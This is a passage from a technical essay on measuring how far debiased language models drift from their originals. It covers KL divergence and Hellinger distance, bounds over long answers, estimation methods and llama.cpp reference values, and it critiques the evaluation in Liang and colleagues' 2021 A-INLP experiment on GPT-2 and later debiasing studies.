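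The team then had the trained model write its answers again, but took the next token from the original model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. Replacing about 5 percent of the tokens, or 29 per answer, lowered accuracy to the original level. In the reverse experiment, the original model wrote the answers, and inserting an average of 38 tokens from the trained model recovered the whole gain. Someone who looked only at the median divergence would have concluded that the two models were practically the same. These experiments concern an ability that training added, and debiasing may not concentrate its changes in the same way. The team found that ordinary fine-tuning on example answers spread the changes over many more positions.

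### Long answers

KL divergence adds up along a text. A model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models is a sum with one term per token. Averaging that sum gives the chain rule, which Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, state in this form:

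KL(original‖modified) for whole texts = the expected total, over all positions in a text, of KL(original‖modified) for the next token.

KL(original‖modified) is an expectation over texts sampled from the original model, while KL(modified‖original) requires texts sampled from the modified model. A divergence that averages 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over 100 tokens and 10 nats over 1,000.

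When positions are independent, their values of 1 − H² multiply. A per-token H² of 0.01 is slightly less than the score of edit A, which moved 0.10 of probability from "doctor" to "nurse". At that rate, 1 − H² falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 0.37, over 100 tokens, so H² for the whole text is about 0.63. Over 500 tokens, H² is above 0.99.

Tokens in real text are not independent, but the result holds without full independence. If H² is 0.01 in every context, we can add up √(p·q) over all possible texts by working backwards from the last token, and each step multiplies the total by exactly 0.99. If the positions are independent but some change more than others, an average H² of 0.01 per token still gives an H² above 0.63 for a 100-token text, because a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal.

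Total variation is at least as large as H², so it is also at least 0.63 for the 100-token text. If each model is equally likely to have written such a text, the best possible guesser would identify the right model at least about 82 percent of the time. At any single position, the same guesser would do only slightly better than chance.

### Meaning

A model can become easy to tell apart from the original without becoming worse. Suppose debiasing swaps the probabilities of "doctor" (0.6) and "physician" (0.2). KL divergence is then

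0.6·ln(0.6/0.2) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.6) ≈ 0.659 − 0.220 = 0.44 nats,

and H² is 0.107. Both are roughly ten times the scores for edit A. Most readers would hardly notice the swap, whereas edit A made "nurse" twice as common.

Merging synonyms, as described earlier, is one remedy, but it treats any two words as either identical or unrelated. Wasserstein distance allows degrees of similarity. It assigns a distance to each pair of tokens, multiplies the probability moved between them by that distance, and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. If the distance from "doctor" to "physician" is 0.05 and the distance from "doctor" to "nurse" is 0.5, the swap scores 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and edit A scores 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so edit A is now the larger change.

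*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na et al., 2026) illustrates the problem with a model that has to name the animal in a picture of a small cat. The original model's most likely answer is "cat", while one modified model's is "kitten" and another's is "table". Jensen–Shannon divergence puts both modified models equally far from the original, but Wasserstein distance puts the "kitten" model closer. The paper uses Wasserstein distance as a penalty during training, but the same calculation would work as a check afterwards.

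The costs are hard to choose. *WASD* (2026), which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, takes them from the distances between the larger model's token vectors. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have vectors that are close together, and this probably applies to "doctor" and "nurse" as well as "he" and "she". A debiasing check with these costs could therefore give little weight to a shift between gendered words. The exact calculation is also impractical for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, which has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so both papers use a faster approximation.

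Words that look interchangeable may also affect the model's later output differently. In the experiment on mathematics answers, *Sparse but Critical* reports that the tokens from the original model were mostly plausible substitutes. The answers still went wrong because each substitute changed the context for everything that followed. Swapping "doctor" and "physician" is probably harmless at the end of a sentence, but the two words alone aren't enough to be sure.

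### What a low divergence guarantees

A low divergence limits how much the expected value of any score between 0 and 1 can change, whether the score measures correctness, a reviewer's judgment of fluency, or anything else. The change is the sum of (q − p) × score over all possible answers, where p and q are the two models' probabilities for a whole answer. This sum is largest when the score is 1 for every answer that became more likely and 0 for every other answer, and it then equals the total variation distance. By Pinsker's inequality, the expected score can therefore change by at most √(KL/2).

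Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TMS*, prove a result of this kind for fine-tuned models, using KL(modified‖original) and averaging over prompts. Their limit, √(2·KL), is twice as large as it needs to be for scores between 0 and 1, so it becomes uninformative at 0.5 nats instead of 2 nats.

The KL divergence in this formula has to cover the whole answer, which weakens the guarantee quickly. With an average of 0.01 nats per token, the limits are:

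| Length of answer in tokens | KL for the whole answer | Largest possible change in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At 200 tokens the guarantee rules nothing out, since a score between 0 and 1 cannot change by more than 1. The alternative bound from the previous section, √(1 − e^(−KL)), stays below 1, but it is already 0.93 at 2 nats.

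KL divergence for the whole answer must be at most 0.005 nats to guarantee that a score changes by no more than five percentage points. For a 500-token answer, that is an average of 0.00001 nats per token. Hardly any modification is that small. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for an open-source program that runs language models, compares two copies of Llama 3 8B that differ only in their 16-bit number format. Their average divergence is 0.000025 nats per token, two and a half times the limit, even though their most likely token is the same 99.7 percent of the time.

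A divergence above the limit therefore means that the guarantee no longer applies, not that the model is damaged. The guarantee works best for short outputs, such as a single-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. It covers only the prompts on which the divergence was measured, so a low figure on encyclopedia articles guarantees nothing about computer code.

### Exact sums and samples

A program can calculate either measure exactly for a single context, but not for whole texts, because there are too many of them. The usual way to estimate KL for texts is to sample them from the first model in the formula and average the logarithm of the probability ratio. This is correct on average, but individual estimates vary a lot and can be negative. For example, Edit B almost eliminated "midwife", which the original model writes one time in a hundred, and this accounts for almost all of its KL(original‖modified)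 of 0.082 nats. There is a 37 percent chance that "midwife" doesn't appear in 100 sampled tokens. The estimate then depends on the slight rise in the probability of "doctor" and comes out at about −0.01 nats.

Amini and colleagues reduce this noise by sampling only the contexts. At each position in a sampled text, they replace the log ratio for the chosen token with the exact KL divergence over the vocabulary. The estimate is still correct on average, is never negative, and varies no more than the simple estimate. It takes little extra computation because the models have already produced the probabilities.

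They tested the method on a version of GPT-2 they had trained to write positive film reviews, estimating KL(modified‖original) for its continuations of 512 prompts. With one sample per prompt, both methods gave an average of 6.76, but the standard deviation was 0.16 for the simple method and 0.11 for theirs. The simple method would need about twice as many samples to match that. A common alternative, which adds a correction to keep estimates from going negative, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its estimates vary so much because the correction includes a ratio that becomes very large whenever the modified model produces text to which the original gave a far higher probability.

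The chain rule does not apply to H², but it can also be estimated by sampling. If the original model generates the texts, the average of √(q/p) estimates 1 − H². The square of each sampled value is q/p, whose expected value is at most 1, so the standard deviation for one text is also at most 1. With 10,000 texts, the standard error is at most 0.01 however different the models are, while the standard error of the simple KL estimate has no such upper bound.

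### Incomplete probabilities

Some companies show users only the few most likely tokens and their probabilities. The safe way to handle this is to pool all other tokens into one category called "other", using the same list of named tokens for both models. Pooling is a form of merging, so the result can't exceed the true divergence, but it may be far below it. If "nurse" and "midwife" both fall into "other", edit B only lowers the probability of "other" from 0.10 to 0.09. KL(original‖modified) is then 0.0006 nats instead of 0.082, and H² is 0.00015 instead of 0.0049.

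Rescaling the visible probabilities so that they sum to 1 doesn't give a lower bound on the divergence. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) does this with the ten tokens that the fine-tuned model ranks highest, partly to keep irrelevant words from distorting the comparison. Rescaling can also hide a change. Suppose "doctor" falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and "surgeon" from 0.3 to 0.15, and no other tokens are visible. After rescaling, "doctor" has two thirds and "surgeon" one third in both models, so the divergence is zero, whereas pooling the unseen tokens into one outcome gives 0.45 nats.

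Rescaling can also exaggerate the divergence. If the two most likely tokens have probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01 and debiasing swaps them, the true divergence is 0.007 nats, but rescaling over those two tokens raises it to 0.23. A list taken only from the modified model will miss any word that debiasing has almost eliminated.

Researchers sometimes discard unlikely tokens to match their text-generation settings, which can make KL divergence infinite, as explained earlier. This is one reason *Sparse but Critical* uses Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds ln 2. H² would have the same advantage.

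### Choice of text

The choice of contexts affects the result. The simplest option is a fixed collection. llama.cpp's contributors normally use the test portion of Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. A fixed collection lets everyone compare models on the same contexts, and the program can store the original model's output once and reuse it, although the file for Llama 3 takes up 37 GiB. The average over such a collection is a good measure of change on that kind of text, but it doesn't equal either KL divergence in the chain rule, because neither model generated the articles.

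A general collection also mixes contexts that mention the group relevant to the debiasing with contexts that don't. If one context in 200 mentions the group, an H² of 0.1 in each of these contexts adds only 0.0005 to the overall average. Averaging the two kinds of context separately would show whether the change is where the designers wanted it.

Text from the original model also misses some changes. Suppose the modified model begins one answer in fifty with an apology that the original would never write, and keeps all other openings in their original proportions. Each of those openings becomes 2 percent less likely, so KL(original‖modified) for the opening is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02 nats. What the modified model writes after the apology doesn't affect the figure, because the original never produces the apology. Only text from the modified model would include it.

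Text from the original model is still a good source of ordinary contexts, particularly when the model's training data are secret. Bansal and Sanghavi (2026), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, generate it by giving the model only the start-of-text token. The average log ratio on this text estimates KL(original‖modified) if the text is a fair sample of everything the model might write. Their samples are only approximately fair because their method excludes the least likely tokens at each step.

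Bansal and Sanghavi's training results give indirect evidence that unprompted text from a model covers a wide range of its abilities. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, a small open model, on mathematics problems, and its average score on older tasks fell from 29.5 to 23.6. Mixing in unprompted text from the original model kept the score at 28.2, compared with 24.7 for a sample of the model's real training data and 25.1 for the original model's own answers to the mathematics problems. Mathematics accuracy was 29.3 percent with the unprompted text and 29.5 percent without it. The main drawback of using this text as test contexts is that nobody controls its topics, so researchers would probably have to add group contexts themselves.

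### Reference values

A KL divergence of 0.03 nats per token means little without something to compare it with. llama.cpp provides a scale for compressed versions of Llama 3 8B, which takes up 14.97 GiB uncompressed. The figures are KL(original‖modified) on Wikitext-2:

| Version | Size in GiB | Mean KL per token, in nats | Same most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| q8_0 | 7.96 | 0.0014 | 97.7% |
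| q6_K | 6.14 | 0.0055 | 96.0% |
| q4_K_M | 4.58 | 0.031 | 91.9% |
| q2_K | 2.96 | 0.45 | 71.1% |

So a debiased Llama 3 8B that scored 0.03 on the same text would differ from the original about as much as a version compressed to less than a third of its size. Its average H² would be at most 0.015, since H² never exceeds half the KL divergence.

The scale does not carry over well to other models. The q2_K method produces a divergence of 0.45 in Llama 3 8B but only 0.11 in the older Llama 2 7B. The documentation warns that results from other programs are not directly comparable. Very small values may be rounding errors. To save space, llama.cpp stores the original model's output with reduced precision, and comparing the uncompressed model with its own stored output gives 0.00055 nats. In the comparison of the two number formats, some tokens had slightly negative divergences, which would be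 impossible with exact arithmetic.

*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) covers many more models. It measures KL divergence in bits per byte on 10,000 passages from the Pile, a large public collection of training text. The median is 0.12 between small models that differ only in the random starting point of their training, 0.40 between a model and its fine-tuned version, and 2.2 between two models picked at random. For fine-tuning, the mean is 1.5, nearly four times the median, so a minority of fine-tuned models must have changed far more than the rest.

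Kishino and colleagues' median for 8-bit compression is 0.44 bits per byte. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 1.2 nats per token, hundreds of times llama.cpp's figure for q8_0. The models, compression methods and calculations all differ. Kishino and colleagues take the difference between the two models' log probabilities for each whole passage, then use half the variance of those differences across passages. This has the same form as the small-change approximation in the previous section, but 0.44 bits per byte is about 430 bits for a typical passage, which is not a small change. Changing the units is therefore not enough to convert one scale into the other. For a debiased model, a better reference is a lightly compressed copy of the same original, with the divergence computed by the same program, in the same direction and on the same text.

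## The 2021 GPT-2 experiment that used both measures

Researchers at first judged the damage from debiasing mainly by perplexity. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), for example, reports that debiasing the word vectors of a small trained network raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 83 to 1,128. That increase indicates serious damage but doesn't show which predictions changed. In a 2021 paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Liang and colleagues also compared the full next-token distributions before and after debiasing. This appears to be the first use of this check in debiasing research.

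The experiment used the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, so its scores are weak evidence about current models. The design is still worth studying because it has a flaw that is easy to repeat. It measured unwanted change only in contexts that mention the groups whose treatment was supposed to change.

### How A-INLP works

The method, A-INLP (autoregressive iterative nullspace projection), adjusts GPT-2's predictions one token at a time as it writes, without changing its weights.

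Liang and colleagues first find "bias-sensitive" tokens. For gender, they take ten word pairs such as "he" and "she", look up their vectors in GloVe (an older collection of word vectors), and find the main directions in which the members of each pair differ. They then select the 500 words that lie furthest along these directions. The list includes "captain" and "football" on the male side and "pregnant" and "midwife" on the female side. For religion, they use triples such as "church", "synagogue" and "mosque". Five annotators checked the top 100 words for each group and judged 32 percent of the words for Islam to be severely negative, including "terror".

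Next, they trained a linear classifier to predict the group from GPT-2's context vector f(c), a list of 768 numbers. The classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, once for each of three classes. It was right 88 percent of the time on simple template sentences but 64 percent on sentences from real text.

The classifier's weights show which directions in the context vector carry information about the group. If u is one such direction, the method replaces f(c) with

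f(c) − u·(u·f(c))/(u·u).

The new vector has no component along u, so a classifier that relies on u gives every context the same score. Vectors with no component along u form the classifier's nullspace, which gives the method its name. The projection comes from *Null It Out* (2020), by Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, who explain that one round is rarely enough because a new classifier can often predict the group from other directions. Liang and colleagues therefore repeat the training and projection 80 times for gender and 50 times for religion. By the end, the classifier is right about 33 percent of the time, which is chance for three classes.

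All the rounds combine into one matrix P, which gives a fully projected prediction r:

r(w | c) = exp(e(w)·P f(c)) / Σ exp(e(v)·P f(c)).

*Null It Out* notes that the projection applied in each round changes the distances between vectors the least of all projections that remove only what the classifier used. But a three-class classifier has up to three directions to remove, so 80 rounds could remove as many as 240 of the 768 dimensions, and some of those will carry information about things other than gender. Liang and colleagues found that more rounds made the model fairer but its predictions worse.

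*Shielded Representations* (2023) points out another drawback, that each projection shortens the vector, eventually to zero. A zero vector gives every token the same probability in every context, which closes the group gap but makes the model useless. Fewer rounds may be enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared 35 rounds with a single, carefully chosen projection on word vectors. The single projection hid gender from a linear classifier about as well and changed the words' nearest neighbours less, although the 35 rounds did better on one test of bias.

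Finally, A-INLP mixes the projected prediction with the original one:

q(w | c) = α·r(w | c) + (1 − α)·p(w | c).

With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α = 1 the method is plain INLP. The weight can be a fixed number, or the program can set it separately for each token. To set it, the program lists the most likely next tokens and keeps only the bias-sensitive ones. As Liang and colleagues define it, α is then

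α = Σ p(w | c)·b(w) / Σ p(w | c),

where b(w) is the word's bias score and both sums cover only the tokens that remain on the list.

Suppose the original model gives "nurse" 0.09 and "midwife" 0.01, as in the hospital example, and their bias scores are 0.5 and 0.8. If no other likely token is bias-sensitive, α is (0.045 + 0.008)/0.10 = 0.53. α was meant to be large when many of the likely tokens are sensitive, but the formula doesn't do this. If both words were ten times less likely, the numerator and denominator would both shrink tenfold and α would still be 0.53. A single improbable word can therefore trigger strong debiasing if it is on the list of likely tokens.

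### The measures of preservation

Liang and colleagues describe their preservation measures in an appendix. One is the probability of the word that actually came next in the source text, where higher is better. They compute it for both versions of a sentence, such as the one with "man" and the one with "woman". The others are KL divergence, computed as KL(modified‖original), and H². Both compare the modified and original models in the same context, and lower is better.

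They present the divergences as a generalization of the first measure, because a divergence covers the whole vocabulary and not just the true next word. They also describe the result as a difference over all tokens, weighted by how likely each token is. This fits KL divergence well. When α = 1, substituting the two softmax formulas gives

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(w)·e(w)·(P f(c) − f(c)) − ln(Z_r/Z_p),

where Z_r and Z_p are the denominators of the two softmax formulas. So KL divergence is the average change in a token's score, weighted by the new probabilities, minus a correction for the change in the denominator. H² has no such reading, since it compares square roots of probabilities. The authors simply name both as suitable f-divergences and don't explain why they need two.

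A set of plots shows the trade-off between performance and fairness. The text and tables contain no values of KL divergence or H² between the original and debiased models, so they don't show how far the predictions moved or whether the two measures ever ranked two versions of the method differently. The discussion of the plots is qualitative. The original GPT-2 had the best performance and the worst bias. Raising α from zero often reduced bias with little loss of performance at first, and α = 1 gave the fairest and least capable model. Setting α separately for each token gave the best results on whole-sentence bias.

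### What mixing guarantees

Although the paper prints no divergences, the mixing formula itself limits them. Every token keeps at least a share 1 − α of its original probability, so q ≥ (1 − α)·p and the ratio p/q is at most 1/(1 − α). Averaging the logarithm of that ratio gives

KL(original‖modified) ≤ −ln(1 − α).

For H², the same inequality implies that Σ √(p·q) is at least √(1 − α)·Σ p, which is √(1 − α). Therefore

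H² ≤ 1 − √(1 − α).

The rise in perplexity is also limited to a factor of 1/(1 − α), because the probability of each word in a test text falls by at most that factor.

| α | KL(original‖modified), at most | H², at most | Perplexity multiplied by at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 1.20 | 0.45 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.68 | 10 |
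| 1 | no limit | 1 | no limit |

These limits hold however bad the projected prediction is, but they apply to a single token. KL divergence adds up along a text, so with α fixed at 0.1, the limit for a 25-token sentence is 2.6 nats.

Mixing also limits the group gap. For any f-divergence and a fixed α, the gap after mixing is at most α times the projected model's gap plus 1 − α times the original gap. If the projection closes the gap completely, mixing with α = 0.5 at least halves the original gap.

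KL(modified‖original), the direction used in the experiment, has no limit that depends on α alone. It is at most α·KL(r‖p), and KL(r‖p) can be very large. In an earlier example, the modified model gave half its probability to a token that had a one-in-a-million probability in the original. Mixing produces that model when α = 0.5 and the projected prediction puts all its probability on the rare token. KL(original‖modified) is then 0.69 nats, which is its limit, while KL(modified‖original) is 6.2 nats.

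In the experiment at α = 1, Liang and colleagues saw many rare and irrelevant tokens gain high probability while several meaningful ones lost a lot. They attribute this to GPT-2's token scores, which are so close together that a small change in the context vector can rearrange the whole prediction. Because the softmax is exponential, moving two scores apart by 5 changes the ratio of their probabilities by a factor of about 150. The bounds are no help at α = 1, where one is infinite and the other is 1, which H² can never exceed. KL(modified‖original) is a good detector of this failure because it rises sharply when unlikely tokens gain high probability. Liang and colleagues introduced mixing partly to contain the problem, but it only reduces it. With α = 0.5, an irrelevant token that has probability 0.2 in the projected prediction still has at least 0.1 in the final one.

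All these guarantees assume that the program mixes probabilities. Liang and colleagues write the formula that way, but just below it they call the original model's term "logits", which are the scores that go into the softmax. Averaging logits can give a very different result. Suppose there are only two tokens, and "doctor" has probability 0.9 in the original prediction and one in a million in the projected one. With α = 0.7, mixing probabilities leaves "doctor" at 0.27, but averaging logits leaves it at about 0.0001. One very bad projected prediction can then reduce a good word's probability to almost zero, and α no longer limits KL divergence in either direction.

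A later test suggests that this matters in practice. Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, measured A-INLP's perplexity on the Wikipedia articles of WikiText-2:

| Model | Perplexity | Limit if probabilities are mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 39.8 | |
| A-INLP, α = 0.6 | 3,622 | 99.5 |
| A-INLP, α = 0.7 | 39,656 | 133 |
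| A-INLP, α set for each token | 117 million | depends on the values of α |

The perplexities of the two runs with a fixed α exceed their limits by factors of about 36 and 300, so the program that produced them can't have mixed probabilities as the formula describes. Averaging logits is a plausible explanation, though the perplexities alone don't prove it. With α set for each token, the model did far worse than uniform guessing, which would have a perplexity of about 50,000, the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

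The rival method that Yang and colleagues were promoting also did badly on the same text, with a perplexity of 1,963. They suspect that such methods shift the model's predictions away from ordinary text because the classifiers guiding them are trained on narrow data.

### StereoSet scores and human ratings

The results that Liang and colleagues do report look much better. On StereoSet, A-INLP brought the religion stereotype score almost exactly to the ideal of 50, and the language modelling score hardly changed. The first five rows below are for religion and the last three are for gender. The religion runs used either 30 or 15 rounds of training for the projection.

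| Model | Stereotype score | Language modelling score |
|---|---|---|
| Religion: original GPT-2 | 58.02 | 88.46 |
| INLP, 30 rounds | 55.91 | 82.83 |
| A-INLP, 30 rounds | 54.57 | 89.13 |
| INLP, 15 rounds | 50.16 | 86.64 |
| A-INLP, 15 rounds | 49.98 | 88.55 |
| Gender: original GPT-2 | 62.67 | 93.28 |
| A-INLP, first setting | 61.87 | 92.14 |
| A-INLP, second setting | 60.56 | 91.68 |

For religion, mixing clearly helped. INLP and A-INLP reached almost the same stereotype score after 15 rounds, but A-INLP kept about two more points of language modelling score. Halving the number of rounds improved the stereotype score of both methods, so more projection didn't mean less measured bias. The gender results are weaker. The stereotype score fell by at most 2.1 points, with a small loss in language modelling.

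The religion result needs some caution because StereoSet has few religion items. In the 78-item set that Chand and colleagues used, 8 points would be about six items. The language modelling score also can't rule out damage of the kind seen at α = 1, since it only measures whether the model rates a sensible option as more likely than a nonsensical one.

Five annotators rated sentences about religious groups on a scale from 1 to 5. Clarity fell from 4.97 to 4.93, content (whether a sentence makes realistic sense) fell from 4.99 to 4.93, and fairness rose only slightly, from 3.93 to 4.00. The average difference in fairness between completions of the same prompt for different religions changed more, falling from 0.74 to 0.59.

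Yang and colleagues got a very different result with gender and race prompts. Three annotators rated the fluency of 200 samples from each model, and the average was 4.03 for GPT-2 and 2.03 for A-INLP. One A-INLP completion of "The woman was thought of" repeated "highly intelligent". In the gender tests, the StereoSet language modelling score fell only from 68.85 to 68.74, and the group gap in Hellinger distance rose slightly, from 0.152 to 0.162. The two studies used different prompts and perhaps different settings, so they don't directly contradict each other. But the second study shows that a model can keep its StereoSet score while its writing becomes much less fluent.

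Liang and colleagues scored whole sentences with a classifier that rates how favourably a text portrays a person, a quality they call regard. On prompts about respect, the difference between men and women in the share of negative sentences fell from 0.160 to 0.003. On prompts about occupations, it fell from 0.084 to 0.034, but the difference in positive sentences rose from 0.004 to 0.012.

The trade-off was also rougher for whole sentences than for single tokens. The authors attribute this to randomness in generation, and a mathematical argument supports that explanation. If a program mixes probabilities with a fixed α and samples from the result, the probability of any given sentence changes smoothly with α, and so does the expected regard score. Jagged curves would then come from scoring too few sentences. Next-token divergences do not have this noise because a program can compute them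 exactly for each context.

In the experiment, once the method had changed the first biased token in a sentence, the rest of the sentence was noticeably less biased even without further debiasing. So a low average divergence over a sentence could come from one large and useful change at the start.

### Measuring preservation on group contexts

To get realistic test sentences, Liang and colleagues searched 948,573 sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, television dialogue and spoken reviews. They collected 15,162 contexts for gender and 1,176 for religion. For each type of bias, they then sampled 100 contexts to measure bias and 50 to measure performance.

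All of these are group contexts. The performance test included no sentences about topics such as tax law or tea, where debiasing should change nothing. Debiasing has to change predictions in group contexts to work, and the divergence counts that change as lost performance.

In the hospital example, the minimum change derived earlier means that closing the gap between the sentences about a man and a woman takes an average H² of at least 0.022 over the two versions. That is about twice the score of edit A, which made "nurse" twice as common. Even a perfect method, with no collateral change, would get this score.

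A plot of this divergence against the group gap would therefore show a trade-off for any successful method. The divergence has to rise as the gap narrows, even if the model loses nothing worth keeping, so we can't determine from the slope alone how much of the rise reflects a real loss.

This objection applies less to comparisons between methods. If two methods reach the same group gap on the same contexts, the one with the lower divergence has probably made fewer unnecessary changes. A low divergence can still be misleading. The authors also tried a gentler version of their method that barely changed most tokens' scores. It preserved the model's predictions but, according to their appendix, was not very effective at improving fairness.

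The probability of the true next word has a similar problem. If the original text continues a sentence about a woman with "nurse", a model that has stopped favouring that word for women gets a lower score. Using both versions of the sentence only partly fixes this, because the "true" word comes from a text about one group and may reflect a stereotype about that group.

Because the design sampled group contexts, it could also miss changes that A-INLP might cause in unrelated contexts. The top 100 words for men include "general" and "tackle", and those for Christianity include "novelty" and "cork". When α is set for each token, A-INLP could apply gender debiasing to a sentence about fishing because "tackle" is among the likely next words.

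Fifty contexts are also too few to find rare failures reliably. If a method ruins the model's prediction in one in 50 contexts, a random sample of 50 will miss the problem about 36 percent of the time.

On the project's code page, Liang and colleagues warn that the script for measuring next-token bias may run into numerical problems on some sentences of the full dataset, and they tell users to discard those sentences. The page doesn't give the cause. If the cause is a probability rounded to zero, which can make KL divergence infinite, the discarded sentences may include some of the most extreme differences. H² would stay finite in such cases, which would have been a good reason to report both measures.

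### Perplexity in a later survey

The next large comparison of debiasing methods went back to perplexity. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques*, tested five methods on GPT-2 and three other models. To measure damage to language modelling, they used a tenth of WikiText-2 and the StereoSet language modelling score. Here are four of their results for GPT-2 after gender debiasing:

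| Method | Perplexity | Language modelling score | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 30.2 | 91.01 | 62.65 |
| Further training on text with gendered words swapped | 35.3 | 90.36 | 64.02 |
| INLP | 42.5 | 91.62 | 60.17 |
| Self-Debias | 31.9 | 89.07 | 60.84 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 87.43 | 56.05 |

Self-Debias prompts the model to write discriminatory text and then lowers the probability of the tokens this prompt makes more likely. SentenceDebias removes the main gender directions from a sentence's vector. It had the best stereotype score but more than doubled perplexity. Meade and colleagues warn that such a result may not be a real success, because a model that chose between the stereotype and anti-stereotype at random would get a perfect stereotype score of 50.

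The researchers tested plain INLP, not A-INLP, and used only 10 classifiers because larger numbers were unstable on GPT-2. Even this milder version raised perplexity by 41 percent, so the average negative log probability of the true next token rose by 0.34 nats. The StereoSet language modelling score went up slightly, and the average score on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, went from 73.01 to 73.06, so neither score reflected the damage. The researchers had fine-tuned the models on each GLUE task first, and they suspect that this let the models relearn what debiasing had removed.

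Wikipedia articles are better than a set of group contexts for detecting collateral change, since most of their sentences have little to do with gender. But they aren't free of stereotypes, so a small rise in perplexity may partly reflect successful debiasing. Schick, Udupa and Schütze used the same collection when they introduced Self-Debias in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing* (2021), and found that its strongest settings raised perplexity slightly.

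Computing perplexity requires running the original and debiased models on every context, and each run produces a full next-token distribution. Meade and colleagues could therefore have calculated KL divergence and H² on the same Wikipedia text with very little extra work.

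## Debiasing methods trained to stay close to the original

Liang and colleagues used a divergence only to test a model after debiasing it. Later researchers included one in the training loss, the number that training tries to lower. One part of this loss falls as the model becomes less biased, and another part, the retention term, rises as the model departs from the original on chosen text.

A retention term that covers text about social groups tends to preserve the stereotypes in that text, but one that covers only unrelated text can't stop the debiasing from going too far.

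A divergence in the loss doesn't always keep the model close to the original. The Jensen–Shannon loss used by Lan and colleagues, for example, measures only the gap between groups. Shrestha and Srinivasan trained models with a KL loss that moves them towards a desired distribution. This reduced bias but made the models worse at predicting hidden words. Adding the ordinary training loss for hidden words consistently improved those predictions, with only a modest effect on bias.

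### Protecting only the group words

In *Toward Fairness in Text Generation via Mutual Information Minimization*, Wang, Cheng and Henao (2023) added a small trainable layer to GPT-2 between the context vector and the softmax. Their fairness loss estimates how much the new layer's output reveals about the gender a sentence mentions, and training lowers that amount. On its own, this loss damages the model's grammar. The model may write "She is known for his way of being a doctor", because it no longer prefers "her" to "his" after "She".

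To prevent this, they added a retention term, KL(original‖modified), computed only over group words, which include "he", "her", "father" and the 1,000 most common American names for each gender. The term applies to partial sentences that already mention a group. It rescales the probabilities of the group words to sum to 1 before comparing the two models.

The divergence over the full vocabulary splits into three parts:

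KL(full vocabulary) = KL(group word or not) + g·KL(among group words) + (1 − g)·KL(among other words),

where g is the total probability that the original model gives to group words. The part among group words keeps "her" more likely than "his" after "She is known for". The part among other words keeps "nurse" more likely than "doctor" after "She works as", which is exactly what debiasing should change. Wang and colleagues keep only the part among group words, without the factor g. They also tried the full vocabulary, and the group gap was slightly larger because the original model's stereotypes passed into the debiased one.

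Their term doesn't help keep "surgery" linked to "doctor", since neither is a group word. To preserve general fluency, they use ordinary language-model training on sentences that don't favour either gender.

They tested the result with prompts about occupations, counting how many completions referred to men and how many to women. The balance score below is the smaller count divided by the larger, so 1 is ideal. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-2.

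| Model | Average balance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.421 | 29.4 |
| A-INLP | 0.516 | 32.0 |
| Equitable Role Alteration | 0.805 | 32.4 |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 0.837 | 31.4 |

Equitable Role Alteration trains a model to imitate predictions that combine the original model's outputs for both genders. Wang and colleagues' method had the best balance of the four and raised perplexity by about 7 percent. The A-INLP result differs greatly from that of Yang and colleagues, who had measured perplexities in the thousands or higher for A-INLP on the same collection. The two teams must have used very different settings or programs.

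### The smallest change that meets a limit on bias

With a retention term, someone has to choose its weight. An alternative is to set a limit on bias and look for the distribution closest to the original that meets it. *Preconditioned Test-Time Adaptation for Out-of-Distribution Debiasing in Narrative Generation* (Shen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes debiasing this way. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) used the same idea earlier to set requirements such as "half of all generated texts mention a female character".

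Suppose each token w has a bias score b(w) between 0 and 1, and the average score under the modified model must be at most τ. Among all distributions q that meet this limit, we want the one with the smallest KL(modified‖original), Σ q·ln(q/p). We add β times the average bias to the divergence, add a multiplier μ to keep the probabilities summing to 1, and set the derivative for each token to zero:

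ln(q/p) + 1 + β·b + μ = 0.

Solving for q gives

q*(w) = p(w)·exp(−β·b(w)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of p·exp(−β·b) over the vocabulary. If the original model already meets the limit, β is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise, β takes the value that brings the average bias down to exactly τ.

To confirm that no other distribution does better, take any q that meets the limit and call its average bias B. Substituting the formula for q* gives

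KL(q‖p) = KL(q*‖p) + KL(q‖q*) + β·(τ − B).

The last two terms can't be negative, so q can't be closer to the original than q* is. The two are equally close only if q and q* are the same distribution.

For example, the bias scores for the earlier hospital sentence about a woman might be 0.5 for "nurse", 1 for "midwife" and 0 for the other two words.

| | Original | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
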